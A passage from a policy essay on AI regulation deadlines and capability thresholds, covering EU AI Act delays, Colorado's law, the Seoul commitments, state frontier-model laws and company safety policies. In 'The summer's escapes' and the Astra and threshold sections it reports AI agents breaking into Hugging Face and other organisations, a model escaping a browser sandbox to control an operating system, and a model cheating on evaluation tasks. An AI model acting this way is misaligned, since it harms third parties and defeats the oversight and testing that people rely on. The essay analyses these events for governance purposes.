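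The Commission said its proposal was "not expected to modify the impact" of the act on fundamental rights, since it left the requirements and the systems they cover essentially unchanged. That is hard to accept, because a right that starts 16 months later is worth less to anyone who needs it in the meantime. The Commission did not estimate this loss. It carried out no impact assessment because, it said, there were no alternatives worth testing and comparing, but Parliament adopted an alternative four months later.

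Delay also rewards firms that did nothing to prepare, and may lead them to expect further delays. In principle, a conditional extension would have handled this better, like the one the EU gave in 2023 to medical device makers that had applied to a certifier. But most providers of listed AI systems don't need a certifier, and some countries had no working authority to review their compliance plans. The lack of authorities was one reason for the delay, and it also made it difficult to grant the delay selectively.

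Lawmakers could instead have set separate start dates for the simpler duties and the technical ones. The recruitment firm did not need a European standard to write down what its software is for, or to let a recruiter overrule the software. If those duties had begun in August 2026 and the technical ones in December 2027, applicants would have had part of the protection on time. Firms would have complained about preparing twice, and some would have had to rewrite their documents once the standards were published. Starting the simpler duties on time still seems worth those drawbacks.

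### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado changed both the law and its date. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, but only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). For high-risk systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, the act imposed a duty of care and required risk management programmes and impact assessments.

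Firms originally had to comply with Colorado's AI act from 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, after failing to agree on what to change. Governor Polis convened a working group that autumn, and the legislature adopted most of its proposals. Polis signed the replacement act on 14 May 2026, and firms must comply with it from 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) adds that the old act had faced a federal lawsuit.

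The state's total delay is 11 months, shorter than the EU's 16 for listed uses, but firms that had prepared in Colorado probably wasted more of their work. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Instead, an organisation that uses an automated system in an important decision must tell people beforehand. If the outcome is bad for someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human review in certain circumstances. Developers must supply documentation on the system's uses and limits.

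The old act also gave some legal protection to firms that followed recognised frameworks for managing AI risk, and the new law removes it. A company that adopted a framework partly for this reason has lost the protection it was promised, though the framework may still make its systems safer. Not every change favoured firms that waited, because the new law has no exemption for small businesses and so places duties on some that the old act would have spared.

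Colorado's law avoids rewarding developers for rushing a launch, which is one of the EU's problems. Its new duties apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). An employer that bought its software in 2024 must therefore give the same notice as one that buys it in 2027.

But Colorado's replacement law again allows the regulator to finish its rules too late for firms to prepare. The National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties. Firms must comply on the same day. He published draft rules on 6 October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted.

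Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind future enforcement and "gives businesses nothing concrete to plan against". He asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period, or separate dates for different duties.

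He is right that a promise of leniency is weaker than an extension, which is also why the railroads wanted Congress to act in 2015. But twelve months seems excessive for duties that are mostly notices, explanations and records, and that firms have known in outline since May. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in some cases firms get 60 days to fix a violation. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the deadline as 1 January 2027, six weeks away.

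## Deadlines for developers of general-purpose and frontier AI models

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Nobody could fine a company for missing the date. Since then, the EU and several American states have set legal deadlines for developers, often for the same kind of document.

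### The Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a company's policy for handling severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu among the signatories.

According to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company's framework had to state the thresholds, chosen by the company, at which it would consider a risk intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below them. The company also had to promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

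Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the Seoul summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only one more by September 2024, from Magic, a start-up that had not yet signed the Seoul commitments. MLex (2025) reported that Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. This brought the number of signatories to 20.

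METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from early 2025, around the time of the deadline, divides the 20 like this:

| Position in early 2025 | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
| Something narrower published | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
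| Nothing published | 7 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The number of frameworks rose from four to eleven in about five months, so the deadline probably made some companies hurry. It had much less effect after it passed. Nvidia published a framework within weeks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March, but METR still counted twelve in December. Of the nine companies without a full framework in early 2025, one had published by the end of the year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories.

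Most railroads and hospitals that missed their deadlines eventually complied. They faced fines or closure until they did, whereas an AI company that missed the Seoul date had already suffered the embarrassment and gained little by publishing a framework in June. A few of the eight may have had little to write about. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see, because it later signed an EU code that requires companies to give one to the regulator.

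### What the companies published

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. It found that ten had not fully met the promise, and gave six of them an F. The ten included Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

The disagreement about Meta and xAI shows how much the count depends on what a framework must contain. In its framework, Meta promised to protect dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company can satisfy that wording while leaving out any protection it decides is too expensive. Capability thresholds and conditions for halting development were both central to the Seoul promise, but even in December 2025, according to METR, three of the twelve published frameworks had no such thresholds and four had no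 halting conditions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

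Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, so a score as low as 18% is better judged against what other AI companies had already written down. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. The scores also cover only what a company has written, so a careless company with a well-drafted policy would score higher than a careful one with a vague policy.

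### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems but kept its dates for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most powerful models, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

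The tools for compliance were late here too. The act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how developers could meet these duties, but the code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The European Commission published the template for the training summary, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July, leaving developers nine days.

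Lawmakers kept the date anyway, but enforcement did not begin for another year, which gave developers much of the benefit of an extension. This suited developers that were merely slow, but it equally protected those that had no intention of complying.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to an October 2026 report by the news site Arab 48. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

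Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that if a developer can't recover some of the information about an old model's training data, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it may explain the gap instead. That is reasonable for a model trained in 2022 by people who have since left. But two years is a long time for an AI model to be on the market. A developer that released a model in July 2025 and withdrew it in June 2027 would never have to publish a summary of its training data, while a rival that released one in late August 2025 had to publish a summary at launch. This exemption does at least end on a fixed date, unlike the one for most high-risk systems.

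### A year without fines

Compliance with the training summary requirement was poor during that year. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. Besides saving effort, the commercial developers had a legal motive to give less detail, because authors and publishers are suing several of them over training data and a detailed summary could help the plaintiffs.

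The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative.

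Some of these requests asked the most advanced developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined the office's informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These companies appeared to be at least partly out of compliance a year after the compliance date. The number out of compliance could be higher, because the office left out companies that were talking to it, or lower, because some recipients may have only older models, which have another year to comply.

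The AI Office would also have five years to impose a fine under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten, so a developer could not simply wait for an old breach to expire.

### The summer's escapes

The most serious enforcement so far concerns how models behaved more than missed deadlines. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed attacks by their models during testing. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026),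 the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had still only asked for information, so it had fined nobody in the first four months.

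Any case will have to deal with the fact that most of the act's duties start when a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official agreed the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. This is sensible, but it would mean that a developer's duties begin when it loses control of the model, which is too late for testing and security work to prevent the damage.

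### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law, as quoted by METR, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

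Most companies of this size had already written a framework for Seoul, so they probably only had to revise it to meet the date. The bigger change is that a company can now be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company was treating as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

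The dispute was over how to interpret a document that OpenAI had written and could change. A company can be fined for carrying on if it promised to pause at a stated level of risk, but it commits to almost nothing by saying it "may consider" pausing. Enforcing companies' own commitments therefore gives them a reason to make weaker ones. The law limits this by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but it doesn't set how strict the company has to be on each.

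New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that dropped this ban, moved the start date to 2027 and brought the act close to California's law. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

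The ban would have been the only part of these state laws to set a standard for the model itself. It would have been hard to apply, because developers would have had to guess what a court would later call unreasonable. Still, courts routinely decide what is reasonable in accident cases, and a duty to be safe, even a vague one, can make a company more careful than a precise duty to publish.

Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, which is hard for a watchdog reading the published text or a state official receiving a report. The later date gives auditors some time to learn the work. A shortage like that of Europe's medical device certifiers is less likely because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

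The federal government may override all three laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers must still meet the state deadlines unless a court or Congress removes them.

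For a developer deciding whether to wait, the chance that the law will be overridden has the same effect as the chance of an extension in the earlier incentive model. Suppose a framework and its reports cost $2 million to prepare, and the developer's cost of capital is 8% a year. Waiting a year saves $160,000. If there is a 50% chance that the law is overridden and a 60% chance of a $1 million fine if it stands, the expected fine is $300,000. This is more than waiting saves, so the developer complies. If compliance cost $200 million, waiting would save $16 million and the same fine would be too small to matter. Fines of this size can get a company to write a document, but probably not to delay a profitable model. The EU's fines can be much larger, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

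### The agencies' deadline of April 2026

One American deadline applies to federal agencies that use AI rather than to developers. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that are a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test each system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure a human can step in, and let people appeal. From 3 April 2026 it must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements.

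The sanction needs no inspector or court. In principle it also puts pressure on developers, because an agency that can't get test results from a supplier has to switch the product off. But the agency decides whether a use is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's essential work. Waivers are sensible for a system that helps doctors spot patients at risk of suicide, for example, because switching it off could lead to deaths, but the official who grants them works for the agency that wants them.

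Agencies must report each waiver to the budget office and publish summaries, so outsiders can at least count the waivers. A low count would not prove that agencies had complied, because an agency does not need a waiver for a system it labels low-impact.

This was the government's second attempt. The Biden administration had told agencies to apply similar practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the systems concerned, with extensions for agencies that asked. The Trump administration replaced those instructions four months after that date. An agency that had used its extension to wait therefore had until April 2026 to apply a somewhat simpler list of practices.

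### What has to exist on the date

| Deadline | What is due | Does it involve testing? | Who decides what is safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, February 2025 | A published framework | The framework must describe it | The company |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | No | Nobody |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes | The company at first, then the AI Office if it disagrees |
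| California and New York | A published framework and reports | The framework must describe it | The company |
| Federal agencies, April 2026 | Minimum practices for each high-impact use | Yes | The agency |

None of these rules sets a pass mark, such as a requirement that a model refuse 99% of a regulator's test requests for help with a nerve agent. The EU's code comes closest, because signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But they choose the levels themselves, so two developers could get identical test results and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release their models.

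There are good reasons for this. When Congress set emission limits for cars in 1970, engineers could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe. But researchers don't agree on how to measure whether an AI model is safe. A model that passes a fixed list of questions may fail when someone rephrases them. If a law had set a pass mark in 2024, the test might well have covered the wrong dangers by 2026.

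A document is also much easier to produce by a given date than a safe building. The landlord in the invented country needs a specification, an alarm and an installer, any of which can be late. An AI company can write a framework in a few weeks with its own staff, so missing the date is better evidence that the company is unwilling to comply than it would be for the landlord. Because the template for the training summary came out late, a company that missed the August 2025 date has an excuse, but a company that has produced nothing a year later does not.

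Meeting the deadline is therefore weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI had published a framework in 2023 and signed the EU's code, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. The documents may have prevented other incidents, and regulators can hold a company to them. But to find out how dangerous a model is, a regulator will have to examine it. Before the AI Office gained the power to do that, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

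## A fixed date or a capability threshold for AI safety requirements

The argument for giving AI developers a fixed deadline draws on the programmes in the earlier sections. It needs four premises:

1. Firms are more likely to meet a standard on time if they believe that the deadline will hold.
2. AI developers respond to much the same incentives as landlords, carmakers and railroads.
3. A government can specify the standard before the deadline.
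4. Waiting is costly enough to justify setting a date despite some uncertainty about the standard.

The first premise has reasonable support. The shipping sulphur limit took effect with few reported fuel shortages after governments could no longer postpone it, and the number of AI companies with a safety framework rose from four to eleven in the five months before the Paris summit. But a framework is only a document, and whether a date would work for a harder requirement depends on the other three premises.

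### A few rich firms and their rivals

Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator can deal with each one directly, as it could with the carmakers. These companies can also afford to comply, unlike some of the commuter railroads and rural hospitals.

Most of what AI developers sell is new. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard once and protect every user the same day. This doesn't work for open models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability thresholds, pointed out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that people who have the weights can undo a model's safety training. The developer can't recall the copies, so a requirement for open models has to apply before release.

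Competition makes a deadline harder to enforce. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion has a new model that would earn €500 million a month in profit. If making the model safe took another three months, waiting would cost the developer €1.5 billion. The maximum EU fine would be €600 million, so the developer would gain by breaking the rule even if the fine were certain. The power to take a model off the market is a much stronger deterrent, because it removes the profit.

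Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) claims that one AI developer's caution can make the world less safe. If that developer pauses to add safeguards and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do useful safety research. A landlord who fits a fire alarm, by contrast, doesn't make the block next door more dangerous. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, since it is a reason to keep selling models. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, also think the problem is real, and add that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

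They seem right, because a law that binds every competitor from the same day removes most of the disadvantage of complying. Rivalry is therefore a better argument against relying on voluntary promises than against legal deadlines. Rivalry still matters between countries, since no government can bind every foreign developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a credible pause would require developers in several countries to verify that the others had stopped, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. But most safety requirements demand much less than a pause, and a company that has to secure its model weights or report incidents loses little to a foreign rival that doesn't.

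### Writing the standard in advance

The third premise is the weakest, although it holds for some requirements. A developer can restrict access to its weights, keep records of what its AI agents do and report serious incidents, whatever its next model can do. Karnofsky noted that many different threats require the same protections, especially strong security. A fixed date suits these requirements well.

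Even for security, the government has to decide how much to require. The research organisation RAND defines a scale of security levels for model weights, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's view that this level is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. A deadline for reaching it would be technology forcing, like the 1970 car standards, but the government would probably have to help developers meet it.

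Safeguards against a model's dangerous abilities are harder to specify, because someone has to establish what those abilities are. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A pass mark for biological risk could therefore be out of date before firms had to meet it.

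### What a 16-month delay means

A building without a fire alarm is about as dangerous in the sixteenth month of a delay as in the first, but AI models may change a great deal in that time.

METR introduced one measure of the change, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually works much faster. The paper found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

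If a delay lasts D months and the horizon doubles every T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(D/T). The EU postponed its duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would double four times in that period, growing by a factor of 16. If the best model at the start of the delay could complete 12-hour tasks, the best model at the end could complete 192-hour tasks, which is more than a month of full-time work.

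The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives estimates for cybersecurity tasks alone. The institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models then did much better than either trend predicted, but the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

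| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 11 months (Colorado's delay) | Growth over 16 months (the EU's delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mostly software tasks, 2026 estimate | 6.7 times | 16 times |
| 4.7 months | Cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 estimate | 5.1 times | 10.6 times |
| 7 months | Mostly software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.0 times | 4.9 times |
| 8 months | Cybersecurity tasks, November 2025 estimate | 2.6 times | 4 times |

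Nobody can yet measure a 192-hour horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was estimated at about 4 hours 49 minutes but could plausibly have been anything from under two hours to more than 20.

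METR (2026) reported in March that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people probably inflates the most capable models' horizons more than the rest. This would exaggerate the growth factor, which would be unaffected if every horizon were inflated by the same proportion. One correction would cut the most capable models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. If only the last value in a sixteenfold rise is too high, a 30% cut to that value leaves a rise of about elevenfold.

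The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR found it to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a mouse. Doubling the horizon also does not double the work a model can take over, because when a model fails less often, its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

These figures measure how fast models are changing, not how much harm a delay causes. Software for ranking job applicants doesn't become 16 times more biased in 16 months, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes. Estimating the harm requires knowing how many people the software affects, how often it treats them unfairly and how much the delayed requirements would have helped. The Commission did not try to estimate the harm when it proposed the delay.

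The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and the rapid change that supports it also weakens the third. If models can change this much in 16 months, a government has reason to act soon, but also to doubt that a detailed standard will still suit the models when firms have to meet it.

### If-then commitments

With a capability threshold, nobody has to guess when models will become dangerous. Karnofsky's primer describes it as an "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

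The best argument for a capability threshold is that people can support it without agreeing on how soon a model will reach it. Someone who expects such a model next year can support the threshold because they think it will soon require serious protections, while someone who thinks the model is decades away can support it because they expect developers to pay for little more than testing until then. A fixed date would force one of them to accept a timetable they consider reckless or wasteful.

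The commitment also gives testers a clear question to answer and helps developers plan. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other abilities might serve as thresholds. According to the news site Transformer, a group of prominent researchers has asked for a similar public policy "blueprint" that sets out in advance suitable responses to possible developments, such as a new model ability or a demonstrated harm.

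Suppose the best model can complete 16-hour tasks, and a law will require stronger security once a model can complete 64-hour tasks. Suppose also that researchers have learned to measure performance on tasks this long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the requirement will apply in eight months. If it doubles every seven months, the requirement will apply in 14. A fixed date 12 months away would be four months too late in the first case and two months too early in the second.

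But the developer still needs time to comply. If the security work takes six months, the developer has to start it when its models reach about 23 hours in the fast case, or about 35 hours in the slow one. A threshold therefore needs an earlier warning level, and nobody can set that level properly without knowing how fast models will improve. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer for this purpose. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine the right size.

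Karnofsky warned that many of the tests then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two, that no test could fully rule out a dangerous ability, and that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing for large profits. He suggested an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. He thought governments might be able to start writing regulations about two years later, once companies had learned which commitments were practical.

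### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable.

The thresholds changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it put its third level of protections into effect for the first time, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic says it developed the filters to meet its own standard. That is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and some other developers have since added similar ones.

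In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Karnofsky led the work, according to Williams and Freund. The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model until the company can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If there is strong evidence that every competitor has good protections, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary. "Highly capable" means roughly a model that could replace or greatly speed up a large team of top researchers.

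Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That may be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. The company still promises to keep its existing protections, publish its safety goals and report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Semafor reports that a board member described the new system as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. But people tie themselves to a mast because they expect to want to get free later. A company that removes a commitment before it becomes hard to keep has the time-inconsistency problem that Kleit described in governments.

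Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because an escape clause already let it lower its protections if rivals lacked similar ones. They think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded companies' safety promises were worthless. Both reactions are reasonable. Anthropic is now more honest about its plans, but outsiders have less reason to believe that the next threshold will make it pause.

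### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

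On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the level.

Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in browser software. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Outside the test, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a computer's operating system.

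OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. When the company tested ways to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on other filters and monitoring to deal with the rest.

In this case the threshold worked fairly well. OpenAI acted on a suspicion 25 days before it confirmed the result, delayed parts of the model's development and restricted access. Not all of this was due to the threshold, because the company had also paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also decided for itself both that the model was dangerous and that its safeguards were good enough.

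The consequences of reaching the level also seem to have softened. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023 and quoted in Karnofsky's primer, the company could continue developing only models rated "high" or below. In 2026, a Critical rating led to stronger safeguards and a short delay. The comparison isn't exact, because the old rating took safeguards into account, so a well-protected Astra might have scored lower. But someone who read the old rule would probably have expected a longer stop.

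The Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's worst known security incident, did not involve Astra and happened when OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, its highest threshold. A threshold can only trigger protections against dangers that the people who set it thought of, at the level of ability they guessed would matter.

### How thresholds slip

A developer can escape a threshold by disputing the test. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The developer could reasonably argue for the first figure, and the regulator for the second.

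A company can also redefine the threshold or narrow the protections it requires. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The 2026 policy replaced this and a higher threshold with a single one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. On 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic's third level of protections took effect, the company excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what they had to prevent, because it did not consider such insiders an important part of the risks in question. Anthropic may have been right to do this, as California may have been right to reclassify hospital buildings, but both changes benefited the people who had to meet the standard by making it less demanding.

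Finally, the measurement can come too late. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, and in September 2026 it listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, for which it had no estimate. Karnofsky's idealised test of whether a model helps people make weapons, an experiment with recruits and a control group, would take far longer. If a requirement applies only after someone has proved that a model is dangerous, each month of testing delays the requirement by a month, as an extension would.

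Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself saw a perverse incentive in its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have led to very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to do so. The carmakers in Yao's model had a similar reason to hold back research that might show a strict standard was feasible.

Governments postpone fixed deadlines in public. Everyone could see the EU move its deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and voters can blame the politicians who did it. Under a capability threshold, a company could decide that a worrying test result is inconclusive, and outsiders may never learn of it. But postponing a date excuses every firm at once, while a dispute over one test affects only one model.

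Independent testing would remove much of this advantage for developers. The regulator could also require protections unless a developer shows that its model is well below the threshold, so that a slow or ambiguous test would delay the developer instead of the safeguard. Anthropic has worked this way since 2024, and OpenAI did much the same when it acted on Astra before it was sure.

### Combining dates and thresholds

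A requirement can apply from a date or a threshold, whichever comes first. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, required the company to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. The European Commission proposed a similar design for high-risk systems, under which the requirements would apply after a decision that compliance tools were ready, or on a backstop date if that came first.

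The strongest objection to a backstop date is that it brings back the waste a threshold is meant to avoid. If a law required every developer to have defences against state spies by 2028, a small company with a harmless model would have to pay for them too. Requiring testing by a fixed date, and the expensive safeguards only once a model crosses the threshold, would largely solve this.

Anthropic originally assessed its models every three months, but found that its teams were so busy running tests that they had little time to improve the tests, so it doubled the interval to six months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A regulator would have to decide whether better tests are worth the longer gap between assessments.

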